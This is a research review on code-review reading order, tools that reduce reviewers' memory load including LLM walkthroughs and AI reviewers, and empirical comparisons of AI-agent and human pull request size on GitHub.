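A reading order can combine grouping with importance. Gyawali and colleagues' tool groups functions that call each other and lists the groups with the most changed lines first. A tool could instead rank the groups by risk, so that reviewers would read the most dangerous code while they are fresh and still see each call near its definition.

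## Does a better order lead to better reviews?

Baum and colleagues tested their theory of reading order in the jEdit experiment by varying the order of the parts in the two large changes. The results somewhat support the theory but are too uncertain to confirm it.

### Building good and bad tours

The researchers looked for five kinds of relation between the parts of each change. In order of priority, these were similarity, declaration and use, class hierarchy, calls, and order within the file. This ranking was an assumption, and a different one would have produced different tours.

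A program then found a best tour for each change. The researchers made a worst tour by repeatedly rearranging the parts by hand and having the program check the result. Worst tours usually mix parts from different files, which ordinary review tools don't do. For a more realistic comparison, they also made a best and a worst tour that kept each file's parts together.

Each participant saw two of these four types of tour, one in each large change. One group saw the best and worst tours with files kept whole, another saw the best and worst with files split up, and a third saw the two worst types. According to the theory, the better of those two is the one with whole files. The researchers varied which tour and which change came first, so that practice or an easier change would not favour one type.

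None of the four types was alphabetical order, which GitHub uses. So even if the best tours had clearly outperformed the others, the result would not have shown how much a reviewer on GitHub could gain from them.

### Defects per hour

| Comparison (better tour first) | People | Median defects per hour | Mean defects per hour | p | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst, files whole | 18 | 8.7 and 5.5 | 9.1 and 6.3 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
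| Best and worst, files split | 18 | 9.4 and 7.0 | 9.4 and 9.8 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Worst with files whole and worst with files split | 14 | 11.9 and 12.1 | 11.4 and 11.8 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

When files were kept whole, median efficiency was more than 50 per cent higher with the best tour. A Cliff's delta of 0.35 means that if you picked one review of each type at random, the one with the better tour would be more efficient about two times in three, ignoring ties. But a difference this large could easily be due to chance. A regression estimated a gain of 2.7 defects per hour, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 5.5, and the data did not fully meet the regression's assumptions.

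When files were split up, the best tour had the higher median but the worst tour had the higher mean. This can happen when a few people do very well with the worst tour, because they raise the mean without affecting the median much.

The group that saw only worst tours had the highest medians, at about 12 defects per hour. Each group had different people in it, so this doesn't mean bad tours help. The result shows how much reviewers differ, which is why an experiment on reading order should compare each person's results across different orders.

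If a good order works by reducing the load on working memory, it should help people with low memory scores most. Eleven of the 18 people in the first comparison scored below the median. Their median efficiency was 10.1 defects per hour with the best tour and 5.3 with the worst (p = 0.054). Based on the published means, the other seven averaged about 7.4 with the best tour and 7.1 with the worst, so nearly all of the gain came from the low scorers.

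This is the most interesting result for the theory, but it is fragile. A participant could score 44 letters out of 50 and still count as "low", and the researchers did not test whether low scorers gained more than the others. In the comparison with split files, the six low scorers did worse on average with the best tour (8.7 compared with 11.0).

### Why the theory is still open

Before the experiment, Baum and colleagues used simulations to estimate that they needed at least 60 people, assuming that they could analyse everyone together and that nobody dropped out. Only 50 people finished, and the data did not suit the planned analysis, so the researchers analysed the three groups separately. With 14 to 18 people in each group, only a very large effect would have been easy to detect.

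The drop-outs also made the groups less comparable. If bad orders drove away the weaker reviewers, those who stayed would make these orders look better than they are. However, people seem to have quit about equally often whichever type of tour they saw. Of the 37 people who gave up during a large review, 23 (62 per cent) were looking at one of the two worst types. The 50 people who finished had seen those types in 64 of their 100 large reviews, because one group saw nothing else.

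Efficiency is also an awkward measure, because an order that encouraged skimming could look like an improvement. Participants spent less time on their second large review than on their first and found fewer defects in total, but they found more per hour (about 8.6 compared with 7.4, calculated from the averages).

The results don't refute the theory either. It predicts higher efficiency only for some unspecified pairs of tours, so a pair that shows no difference is compatible with it. To refute it, an experiment would have to show that people reliably do worse with a supposedly better tour.

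### Orders that people prefer

Participants also said which of their two large changes had the more complicated structure. Twenty-six chose the one they had read in the worse order, 13 chose the one in the better order, and 11 saw no difference. If order had no influence, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 13 would occur about 5% of the time.

The same people were almost evenly split over which change they had understood better, with 22 naming the one in the better order and 18 the other. Their answers to comprehension questions didn't consistently favour the better order either. With whole files, they got 67 per cent right after the best tour and 57 per cent after the worst, but with split files they got 61 per cent right after the best tour and 65 per cent after the worst. People may notice that an order is unpleasant but work around it by scrolling and searching, with little effect on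 the result.

Fregnan (2018), in *Automatic Ordering of Code Changes for Review*, built a tool that applies the theory to the edits in a commit. Fregnan evaluated whether developers found the tool's relations and the resulting order useful. Their opinions can indicate whether developers would use such a tool, but not whether they would find more defects with it.

Research on the order of methods within a class is another reason to be careful with preferences. Geffen and Maoz automated four ways of ordering methods and tested how well people understood the resulting code. According to Baum and colleagues, people tended to understand code faster when methods that call each other were close together, especially if they had little experience, but the results were not statistically significant. Naim (2024) reports in *Beyond Syntax* that order had little or no effect on the number of correct answers.

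Naim ran a similar study with 12 participants, nearly all of them students, who read four short Java classes. The methods were in random order or followed one of three rules: callers before callees, sorting mainly by access level (which other code may use a method), or grouping by the data they work on. Out of 36 answers for each order, participants got 23 right with the random order, 23 with grouping by data, 21 with callers first and 20 with sorting by access level. They took longest to read the classes with callers first, but none of these differences was significant. When participants chose between the three rules for another class, they picked callers first most often.

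The study was small. Each class had only seven methods, which all fitted on one screen, so a better order could not have helped much.

### More comments in the right places

Olewicki and colleagues tested a different order at a large software company, putting "hot-spots" (files that need a comment or a revision) first. They used changes that other employees had already reviewed, so they could look up which files had received comments or later revisions instead of predicting them. The experiment therefore shows what a perfect prediction might achieve, but the researchers' actual models were far from perfect.

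Twenty-nine developers were each asked to review two five-file changes from a part of the system they had worked on, one in alphabetical order and one with the hot-spots first. A second developer was assigned each pair of changes with the orders swapped. The developers completed 55 reviews in total.

Reviewers wrote an average of 2.9 comments with hot-spots first and 2.3 in alphabetical order, and the median review took 11.4 minutes in both orders. They commented correctly on 23 of 80 hot-spot files (29 per cent) when these came first and 18 of 88 (20 per cent) in alphabetical order. If the files are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Even with a perfect ranking, reviewers did not comment correctly on most of the files that earlier reviewers had commented on or that the author had later revised.

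A hot-spot also need not contain a defect, because a file counts as a hot-spot if somebody asked a question about it or the author later tidied it up. If a participant found a serious fault that the original reviewers and the author had all missed, the comment would count as a false alarm. Olewicki and colleagues planted no defects, so they couldn't measure what share of defects participants found.

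A problem with sorting by hot-spots supports the principle of keeping related parts together. The sorting sometimes separated a C++ header file from the source file that implements what the header declares. In three of the 27 hot-spot reviews, the reviewer commented that the header was missing, then deleted the comment after finding the file further down.

### Experiments that counted defects

Few experiments have changed the reading order and counted the defects found. The file-position experiment did, but it swapped two files with unrelated defects, so it shows what can happen to a file read late, not whether grouping helps. Dunsmore's systematic technique also prescribed an order, but his students had to write specifications as well, so the effect of order can't be isolated.

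Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and others in which 93 developers completed more than 150 reviews. Some started with the tests, some started with the production code, and others saw only production code. Those who started with the tests found a larger share of the defects in the tests and about the same share of those in the production code. If order only moved attention from one file to another, they should have missed more defects in the production code. This is encouraging for choosing an order deliberately, although the experiment concerns two broad kinds of file and not the distance between related parts.

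No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have rearranged the related parts of a code change and counted the defects that reviewers found. Neither of the large studies by Rahman and colleagues changed the reading order.

Baum and colleagues consider their results promising enough to justify more work on tools that sort changes. They point out that a team could adopt such a tool with little effort or risk, whereas each reviewer would have to learn a reading technique. This is a reasonable argument for offering a better order as an option, but making it the default would need stronger evidence, because some developers value knowing where to find a file.

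### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would compare the alphabetical order with one that keeps related parts together. It should test only these two orders, because each additional one would leave fewer participants for each comparison. Each participant would review two changes, one in each order, with the order and the change balanced as in the jEdit experiment. The main outcome would be the share of delocalized defects found. The share of local defects found would serve as a check, because if the better order works by making parts easier to connect, it should help mainly with delocalized defects.

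The number of participants depends on how large an improvement the experiment should be able to detect. In the large jEdit changes, people found about 27 per cent of the delocalized defects. Suppose a better order raises this to 37 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the standard formula gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.37 × 0.63) / 0.10² ≈ 337

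opportunities to find a defect in each order. With three delocalized defects per change, that means about 112 people. If only 54 per cent finish, as in the jEdit experiment, more than 200 would have to start. An improvement to 47 per cent would require only about 30 finishers.

These figures are rough because the formula treats every opportunity as independent. Someone who finds one defect is more likely to find another in the same review, which increases the number of people needed. Comparing each person's two reviews reduces that number.

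The researchers should use several kinds of defects, since half of the delocalized ones in the jEdit experiment were swapped arguments. Related pairs should appear equally often near the top and the bottom in both orders. Otherwise, the position effect could be mistaken for a benefit of grouping. The researchers should also record how much code separates each pair, because the alphabetical order sometimes puts related files next to each other anyway.

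If every review lasted a fixed time, reviewers couldn't appear efficient just because they stopped early. The results should include reviewers who give up, along with whatever they had found by then, so that an order doesn't look better because it made weaker reviewers quit. Paying every participant would probably keep more of them than a lottery would.

The researchers could recruit within one large company, as Olewicki and colleagues did, so that people can review code from a system they know. They could also ask which order people preferred and count their comments, but they should report these results separately from the defects found.

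Testing whether a better order helps people more if they have less working memory would take a much larger experiment. Detecting a gain that is ten percentage points larger in the half with lower working memory scores than in the upper half would take roughly 450 finishers, about four times as many as detecting a ten-point gain overall.

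## Which tools take over part of the reviewer's memory work?

A better reading order shortens how long a reviewer has to remember the definition of `columnMoved`. A tool can display the definition when the reviewer reaches the call, which leaves almost nothing to remember. Researchers have built several such tools, and companies now sell others in which a language model explains the edits.

### Reviewer and tool as one system

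In *HASTI* (2002), Andrew Walenstein argued that many programming tools are useful because they "beneficially reengineer developer cognition". In *Theory-based Analysis of Cognitive Support in Software Comprehension Tools*, he complained that researchers had learned a lot about building good tools but seldom used theories of cognition to explain why they worked. Baum and colleagues credit him with applying the idea of a joint cognitive system to software development. On this view, a person and a computer form one system that has to remember, search and compare, and the designer decides which of them does each task.

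Baum and colleagues applied the idea to code review, arguing that the system becomes more efficient when the tool takes over some of the reviewer's mental work. To catch the swapped arguments in the jEdit change, the system has to recognise that the call and the definition are related, find the definition, keep the order of its parameters available and compare that order with the call. A program can do everything except the comparison by analysing the code. The comparison requires knowing that `getToIndex` returns the destination, so most tools leave it to the reviewer. A checker that matched the names of arguments and parameters might catch this swap, but it would fail if the programmer had named the two values `a` and `b`.

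Baum and Schneider call programs designed this way "cognitive support review tools" and expect them to form a new generation of review tools. Current tools such as Gerrit and Crucible can show any kind of text file. A tool that connects calls with definitions has to understand the programming language, so it supports fewer kinds of file. Baum and Schneider also distinguish cognitive support tools from reading techniques like Dunsmore's, which change how the reviewer works but don't take over any of the work.

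Other researchers think reviewers do well when they work actively or read with discipline, and Baum and colleagues leave open which view is right. If active work matters most, a tool that makes a review easier could also make it worse.

### The definition beside the call

A two-pane diff shows two versions of the same code, but to notice the swapped arguments, a reviewer needs to compare the call with the definition in the same version. Heander's *Towards Modeling and Improving Human Centered Code Review* presents a prototype, designed with help from developers, for comparing separate blocks of code. With the call in one block and the definition in the other, the reviewer could check the arguments without remembering either. But the reviewer would first have to choose these two blocks, and someone who doesn't suspect a mismatch has little reason to do so.

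Programming environments let developers jump from a call to the definition. One professional whom Baum and Schneider interviewed thought that reviewing purely in Crucible "only works for trivialities", because it lacks many features of a programming environment. Baum therefore built his own review tool, *CoRT*, as a plugin for the Eclipse programming environment. CoRT collects the edits from a Subversion repository. A reviewer who reaches the call to `columnMoved` can follow Eclipse's link to the definition instead of searching for it.

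Baum used CoRT for research and in a partner company's regular work. He concentrated on providing a good reading order and automatically detecting parts that a reviewer can skip. The company's regular use suggests that the tool is practical, but only a comparison with another tool could show that reviewers find more defects with it.

In *CHANGEVIZ*, Gasparini, Fregnan and colleagues describe a web tool that automatically shows the links between method calls and definitions. It places a bar on each side of a GitHub diff. Next to each method call, the right bar shows the method's name and parameters and where it is defined. Next to each method definition, the left bar lists the calls to that method from anywhere in the project. A pencil symbol marks files that the pull request also edits.

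Of the tools described here, ChangeViz suits the defect in the jEdit change best. The reviewer would see the call with `e.getToIndex()` and `e.getFromIndex()` on the same line of the screen as the signature `columnMoved(int from, int to)`. The order of the files would no longer matter, and the reviewer would not have to know beforehand to remember the parameter order.

ChangeViz would help less with the other delocalized defects discussed above. When a defect depends on what a method does, the reviewer has to click on the definition, which opens in a window over the diff, and then remember the call while reading the method. ChangeViz also follows only methods, so even a Fortran version would not have connected the counter `NCHNGE` with the test in the main routine. It leaves out methods from external libraries, which would probably exclude the calls that made the fault in `purge` hard to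 see. Because it analyses the code without running it, it can't determine which version of a method will run when books and videos each have their own.

Gasparini and colleagues chose some of these limits deliberately. Their tool shows links only for the new version of the code, to avoid giving the reviewer too much information. It also doesn't let the reviewer continue from one definition to the next, because research on Stacksplorer, an earlier tool with the same two bars, suggested that following several links at once is mentally demanding. Developers completed maintenance tasks faster with Stacksplorer, which is encouraging, but maintenance is a different task from looking for defects.

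Gasparini and colleagues evaluated the design before they built the tool. Eight developers commented on a storyboard, and the researchers revised the design three times. Twelve people, some of whom may have been among the eight, then watched a video of less than five minutes and filled in a usability questionnaire. The researchers had removed two of its ten items because nobody could try the tool yet. The design scored 66.67 out of 100, between "OK" and "good", but this reflects how usable the design looked, since nobody had reviewed any code with it. Developers later carried out review tasks with the finished tool in a preliminary experiment, and the results suggested that its features are valuable to reviewers.

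GitHub's *Finding changed methods and functions in a pull request* describes a more modest aid, a list that helps readers find the edited functions in files written in Go, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, PHP and Ruby. Java is not one of these languages, so the list would not cover the jEdit change. In a supported language, the list would make an edited definition quicker to find, but the reviewer would still have to decide to look for it.

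### Drawing the change

Links work well for one call at a time, but a reviewer with 21 change parts also needs to know which of the 210 possible pairs are worth comparing. *Graph-based visualization of merge requests for code review* (Fregnan, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2023) presents ReviewVis, a tool that draws the classes and methods in a change as points in a graph. (A merge request is another name for a pull request.) Nine professional developers at a company gave feedback on the tool, and 37 people answered an online survey. After this positive response, the researchers surveyed another 31 people about whether the graph helps reviewers understand a change. Developers thought ReviewVis could help them find their way around a change and understand it. These are opinions about the tool, like those in the ChangeViz survey, and the study's abstract reports no count of defects.

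A line between the call and `columnMoved` would show the reviewer that the two belong together. It would not show that the arguments were in the wrong order, so the reviewer would have to open both pieces of code and compare them. With a graph, the reviewer no longer has to remember which parts are connected, but still has to keep track of the details. How much that helps depends on which connections the tool draws. In the pull requests that Gyawali and colleagues analysed, most edited functions had no call connection to another edited function, so a graph based only on calls would be mostly unconnected points.

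A graph of the edited code also leaves out everything the change does not touch. Fadhel and Sekerinski (2021) propose diagrams called Striffs, which show how the incoming code relates to the existing system. A Striff could include the main routine of the Fortran database, but it would have to show that the routine uses the same counter as `RESTORE`, and a diagram with that much detail soon becomes crowded.

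### Hiding edits and recording progress

If interference causes forgetting, hiding irrelevant code between two related parts should make the first easier to remember. *RefactorInsight* (2021) describes an IntelliJ IDEA plugin that does this for refactorings, which are edits that restructure code without changing its behaviour. The plugin detects them in Java and Kotlin, folds them in the diff and leaves a short description in their place. Müller, who announced the GitHub pull request version of SemanticDiff, a commercial diff viewer, says it hides edits that affect only style and recognises moved code.

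The small jEdit change contains no lines to fold away, but many of the 490 visible lines in the file-operations change were moved code. Folding those lines away would leave a reviewer less to read between the swapped arguments and the definition they contradict.

Reviewers already try to skip irrelevant edits by hand. One professional interviewed by Baum and Schneider had a feeling for which files matter but worried about missing a relevant edit in the others. A tool that hides irrelevant edits can also hide a relevant one by mistake. Suppose a developer reverses the two parameters of `columnMoved` and forgets to update one call. The edit to the definition looks like a refactoring, but it is the only sign in the diff that the remaining call is now wrong. If the tool hides it, the reviewer may not think to check the calls.

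A tool could look for such mistakes before hiding anything. *Support Systems for Modern Code Reviews (II)*, a summary of 20 studies, describes RefDistiller, which searches manual refactorings for edits that change the program's behaviour. One of its two techniques uses templates to find missing edits, such as the forgotten call in this example.

Tools can also record what the reviewer has already done. GitHub lets reviewers mark a file as viewed, so those who depart from the listed order don't have to remember which files are left. But finding a delocalized defect means relating two places in the code, and a reviewer could mark both jEdit files as viewed without having compared the call with the definition. Notes would be more useful for this defect. If the tool kept a reviewer's note on `columnMoved`, such as "takes the origin first", and displayed it beside every call, the note would be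 harder to ignore than Dunsmore's written specifications.

### Explanations written by language models

Code analysis finds relations that follow from the rules of a programming language. A language model can also group edits by purpose, such as a new feature with its help text and settings, even though these may not call each other. It can write a walkthrough, which is a guided explanation of what the change does and why.

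In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) compared their design with products on the market. They report that CodeRabbit and Harness AI offer some form of walkthrough or overview. Graphite supports stacked pull requests, which divide a large task into a series of smaller ones that people can review separately. Developers have to divide the task before the review, whereas a grouping tool would organize a change they had already submitted.

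A good walkthrough of the jEdit column change might explain that the table calls `columnMoved` when the user drags a column, and that the method takes the old position first and the new one second. A reviewer who read this before the code would know to check the order of the arguments in the call. This helps only if the model's walkthrough includes the parameter order, and a model has no more reason than a human reader to single out that detail unless it has already detected the mismatch.

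### A design for reviewing agents' changes

Heander and colleagues worked with JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, to find out what developers want when they review an AI agent's changes across several files. They invited 17 practitioners, most of them software engineers, to a workshop where the participants wrote down 64 problems on sticky notes. Broken code came up 13 times, code that did not match the developer's intention eight times and cognitive load six times. Participants complained in four notes that the AI could not take in enough context.

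The participants also voted on which groups of problems were dangerous, giving 12 of the 17 votes to trust and five to lack of control. Heander and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding how much to trust each part of a change. An agent presents all its code with the same confidence, so reviewers feel they have to read every line carefully. The researchers think this uncertainty also causes most of the cognitive load.

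That interpretation depends partly on their decision to set aside the two most frequent problems, which they thought agents should deal with while writing the code. They also didn't measure anyone's load, so the notes can't show whether reviewers struggle because they don't know which code to trust or because they can't keep the connections between files in mind. Both could be true. A reviewer wouldn't need to remember `columnMoved` if they trusted the agent completely, but would have to check every call against its definition if they trusted nothing.

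Seven of the participants returned for another workshop and sketched a review tool with three levels:

1. An overview explains the whole change. It can include an architecture diagram, a diagram of how data moves through the program, a walkthrough and a chart of how many tokens the model spent on each part.
2. The reviewer then goes through the files one at a time, with each file and line rated for risk. Code that has rarely changed in the project's history counts as riskier. An AI "judge" checks the change and marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights, and a "security cage" limits what the agent can do on the developer's computer.
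3. Finally, the reviewer reads the code in chunks. A chunk here is the smallest set of edits, in one or more files, that can go into the program without breaking compilation or the tests. It has no necessary connection with a chunk in memory.

The third level comes closest to the principle of keeping related parts together, but the definition of a chunk can separate the parts of a delocalized defect. The call to the new `columnMoved` method doesn't compile without the method, but the method compiles without the call, so a tool that looked for the smallest possible sets could present the method on its own. In the `timeout` example, every edit compiles separately, so unless a test depended on the unit of time, the tool could put the declaration and its uses in different chunks. Delocalized defects often survive until review because the compiler and the tests miss them, so the compiler and the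 tests are a poor guide to which edits a reviewer should compare. The tool would also need to use shared data, similarity or purpose.

The risk ratings give little information about new code, such as the method `columnMoved`, because it has no history. The assumption that stable code is riskier to edit is also debatable, since code that keeps needing repairs changes often. Reading file by file in the middle stage can separate a call from its definition again.

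A JetBrains designer turned the sketches into a prototype with fixed explanations and verdicts instead of live model output. The researchers showed an animation of it in an online survey. They received 97 responses and kept 43, discarding 54 that appeared to come from language models. About a third of the 43 respondents had taken part in an earlier workshop.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the chunks 3.91 on average, the file level 3.69 and the overview 3.50. Seventy-two per cent said they would use such a tool, and 63 per cent expected it to reduce the effort of reviewing. Several wrote that chunks would help them understand a change even if the edits could not go into the program separately. Chunks could then be defined in a more useful way than the current definition based on compilation. Five people preferred to move freely between the views rather than follow three fixed stages.

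Heander and colleagues call these results directional. Nobody reviewed a real change with the prototype, and people who volunteer for such a study probably like AI tools more than most. As with the ChangeViz survey, the expectation of less effort doesn't show that reviewers would still find the same defects, because they might check less.

### When an explanation hides the defect

A walkthrough can mislead a reviewer even if everything in it is true. Suppose it reads, "When the user moves a column, the table calls `columnMoved`, which moves the matching entry in the list." This fairly describes what the author meant to do but leaves out the order of the arguments. A reviewer who has read it may recognise the call as the step described and go on to the next file without checking that order.

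If the agent that wrote the code also writes the walkthrough, it may repeat its mistake there. An agent that wrongly believed `columnMoved` takes the destination first could describe the call that way, so the explanation would match the incorrect call. The reviewer would find the error only by reading the definition, which the walkthrough was supposed to make unnecessary.

A wrong grouping can do similar damage. Visible groups suggest that the reviewer can finish one and forget it before starting the next. If the call is in a group named "user interface" and the definition is in one named "data model", the reviewer has less reason to compare them than in a plain list, where the similar file names are at least next to each other.

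The AI judge is meant to catch such errors, but its verdicts come from a language model too. Heander and colleagues want the interface to make clear that these verdicts are only probable, so that reviewers use them to choose where to look but still make the decision themselves. A red light on a harmless line wastes some time, but a reviewer who sees a green light on the call to `columnMoved` might skip the comparison.

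Several findings suggest that relying on explanations or summaries instead of the code is a real danger. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers relied too much on AI output. In White's experiment with the vibrating motor, about a quarter of the students read Gemini's explanations instead of the code. In Dunsmore's hotel experiment, readers who had summarised each method were more likely to miss the parameters in the wrong order. That experiment may come closest to measuring the danger, although it involved no AI.

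None of these studies compared reviewers given a correct walkthrough with reviewers given an incomplete one or none. Such an experiment could use the jEdit changes unchanged. The important result would be how many reviewers with the incomplete walkthrough missed the swapped arguments, because a tool that helps on average could still make the defects it omits harder to find.

### Letting an AI look for the defect

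An AI reviewer could also take over the comparison. Heander and colleagues report that Claude Code runs several reviewing agents and labels their findings by severity, that OpenAI's Codex focuses on high-priority problems, and that CodeAnt also assesses how much of a system a fault could affect. GitHub says its Copilot assistant accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site.

A language model can have both files in its input at once, so the definition of `columnMoved` remains available to it, whereas a person may forget it. The model may still fail to connect the two files, and it can't use code that isn't in its input. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, surveyed 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025 and found a "context gap", in which models often lack information about a project's history or architectural constraints. A human reviewer who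 saw only the diff with the `NCHNGE` line would have the same problem. An agent that can open other files could find the test in the main routine if something prompted it to look there.

The evidence on people who review with AI help is less favourable than the number of products suggests. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but did not report more serious ones. They suspect that the AI drew attention to the easier problems. Yang and colleagues add that AI help can increase the total work, because somebody has to check the AI's comments. Models have improved since these studies, so AI may now help reviewers more.

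Severity is also a poor guide to how an AI reviewer handles defects that span files. The swapped arguments break a visible feature, while the miscounted `NCHNGE` only wastes a little time, but a reviewer has to combine distant pieces of code to find either. To measure this ability, researchers would have to plant delocalized defects, some with all the evidence in the diff and some with part of it elsewhere, and run each AI reviewer with and without access to the rest of the project. If a reviewer missed the swapped arguments with both files in its input, more context would not solve the problem. If it found them but missed the miscount until it could open the main routine, it would need better access to code, which would help human reviewers too.

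## Are agent changes larger and more scattered than human ones?

In public GitHub records of popular open-source projects, the typical change written wholly or mostly by an AI coding agent touched about as many files in 2025 as the typical human change. People often complain that agents' changes are too large and scattered for a reviewer to hold in mind, but these records don't support the complaint about size as a general rule. Changes written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do tend to be larger. The evidence on the very largest changes is poor.

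### Files, folders and bits

Dispersion is how widely a code change's edits are spread across a project. The simplest measure is the number of edited files. Researchers also count folders, but some count top-level folders and others count the immediate parent folders of the edited files. Suppose an agent edits `src/cart.py` and `tests/test_cart.py`, while a person edits `src/cart/total.py`, `src/users/login.py` and `src/mail/send.py`. The agent's change is more dispersed by top-level folders (two against one) but less dispersed by immediate parent folders (two against three).

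Neither count shows how the edits divide among the files. Change entropy does:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the edited files, and *p* is a file's share of the edited lines. If all 100 lines of a change are in one file, *p* is 1 and the entropy is 0 bits. If the lines are spread evenly over eight files, each *p* is 1/8 and its logarithm is −3, so *H* = 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. With 93 lines in one file and one line in each of seven others, the change still touches eight files, but its entropy is about 0.56 bits.

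*Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (2019) credits this version to Kamei and colleagues. Hassan's older version measures how changes scatter across a whole system over a period. According to *Co-Change Graph Entropy* (2025), systems with more scattered changes tend to have more defects later, but that doesn't show that reviewers found any particular change harder to follow.

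None of these measures counts the links a reviewer has to trace. Correcting one spelling mistake in each of eight files gives an entropy of 3 bits, yet the reviewer can check each file on its own. Changing `timeout` from seconds to milliseconds in a single file gives an entropy of 0, but the reviewer has to compare the declaration with every use. The measures also ignore unedited code, such as the line in the Fortran database that explained the `NCHNGE` counter.

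### Four comparisons

Most comparisons of agent and human changes use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Its most studied part has 33,596 agent pull requests from 2,807 GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

AIDev also has 6,618 human pull requests from the first half of 2025. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared closed agent and human pull requests. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared only merged ones, so the two studies largely describe the same changes. Neither study matched the agent and human pull requests by project or task.

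Two other studies matched agent and human pull requests more closely. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, followed Python repositories until November 2025. They divided each repository's period of agent activity into quarters and drew equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from each quarter. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, collected human pull requests from the same repositories and seven months as the agent ones, with at most 200 of each kind per repository.

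| Study | Pull requests | Edited files | Edited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Ghaleb | 31,268 agent, 6,135 human | Median 3 for agents, 4 for humans | Median 90 for agents, 88 for humans (not significant) |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | 24,014 agent, 5,081 human | Fewer for agents, medium effect | Fewer for agents, small effect |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | 2,275 agent, 2,275 human | Fewer for agents, negligible effect | No significant difference |
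| Russo | Both kinds from 282 repositories | Median 3 for both | Somewhat more for agents |

The medium effect in the second row (a Cliff's delta of 0.45) is hard to reconcile with the small gap that Pham and Ghaleb found in much the same data. Ogenrwot and Businge also describe human pull requests as often involving more commits (saved sets of edits), but their totals work out to about 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one. A few agent pull requests with a huge number of commits could explain this, but the second-row result deserves less weight than the other three.

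Results differ on whether agent changes touch more folders than human ones. Pham and Ghaleb found a median of one parent folder for agents and two for humans. Russo found that agents touched slightly more top-level folders, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Both could be right, since the two studies counted different kinds of folders and used different human pull requests for comparison.

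Matching by repository matters because projects differ in how they organise code. Suppose every change touches two files in a small project and six in a large one, regardless of who writes it. If 80 per cent of agent changes but only 40 per cent of human ones go to the small project, agents will average 2.8 files per change and humans 4.4. The gap in the number of files disappeared in Russo's comparison within repositories, which fits this explanation.

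### Which agent?

An average over all agents also hides differences between them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared each agent's merged pull requests with human ones. In their results, a positive Cliff's delta means that the agent's changes were larger:

| Agent | Edited files | Edited lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Devin | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Codex | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Cursor | −0.13 | −0.04 |
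| Copilot | −0.19 | −0.17 |

Even the largest of these effects counts as small, and the figures for Claude Code rest on at most 166 merged pull requests. But an earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a difference in the same direction. Pull requests written with Claude Code added more code than human ones from the same authors and projects.

Codex accounts for 65 per cent of the agent pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb started from, and Claude Code for 1.4 per cent, so the study's medians mostly describe Codex. In a later release of AIDev, which runs to March 2026 and is not limited to popular repositories, about 20 per cent of the pull requests come from Claude Code. An average over today's agents could well be higher, even if no individual agent's behaviour had changed.

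### Tasks and authorship

People also give agents different work. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 43 per cent of agent pull requests added features, compared with 28 per cent of human ones. After bug fixes, the next most common work was documentation and tests for agents, and routine chores and build settings for humans. Developers may also choose Claude Code for broader tasks, in which case the size of its changes reflects the task as much as the agent.

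The repository seems to matter more for the size of agent pull requests than for the size of human ones. Russo found that differences between repositories made up a larger share of the variation in size for agent pull requests, by ten percentage points when measured in lines and nine when measured in files. The same agent may therefore make compact changes in one project and sprawling ones in another.

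Researchers can't always tell whether a person or an agent wrote a change. They usually recognise agents by a bot account, a branch name or a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which developers can remove. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found explicit traces of agents in 5 per cent of AIDev's "human" pull requests. It also describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only completed lines of code. Its commits had no agent signature, so a dataset would normally count it as human.

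Unsigned agent work is counted as human, so if it is unusually large, it makes human changes look larger and hides part of the difference. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human commit grew from 16 changed lines in 2023–24 to 21 in 2025–26. Unlabelled AI help could be one reason, though the data can't confirm it. Human work can also be counted as an agent's, because a pull request is still classed as the agent's after a developer has added edits by hand.

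### The largest changes

The median doesn't measure how often reviewers get the huge changes they complain about. Two groups can have the same median of three files even if one has ten times as many 50-file changes.

Ogenrwot and Businge report that human pull requests had the longest tail of very large changes. Horikawa and colleagues offer newer and larger data, from 1,226 long-established repositories between June 2025 and August 2026. They compared commits instead of pull requests and left out Codex. The means below follow from their totals:

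| Author of commit | Median lines | Mean lines | Mean files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60 | 635 | 8.1 |
| Copilot | 26 | 796 | 7.0 |
| Human | 21 | 720 | 7.3 |

The typical Claude Code commit changed almost three times as many lines as the typical human one, but the mean was lower for Claude Code. A few enormous commits can raise a mean far above the typical size. If 999 commits change 21 lines each and one adds a library of 700,000 lines, the mean is 721. Nobody reads such a library line by line, so the means don't show whether agents or humans write more of the large changes that a reviewer has to understand.

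Comparing commits can also mislead because many projects combine all the commits of a pull request into one when they merge it, and Horikawa and colleagues kept these combined commits. If projects do this more often with agent work, agent commits will look larger even when the pull requests are the same size. It would be more useful to compare the shares of agent and human pull requests in the same repositories that exceed a size that is demanding to review, such as 20 files, after removing generated and copied code.

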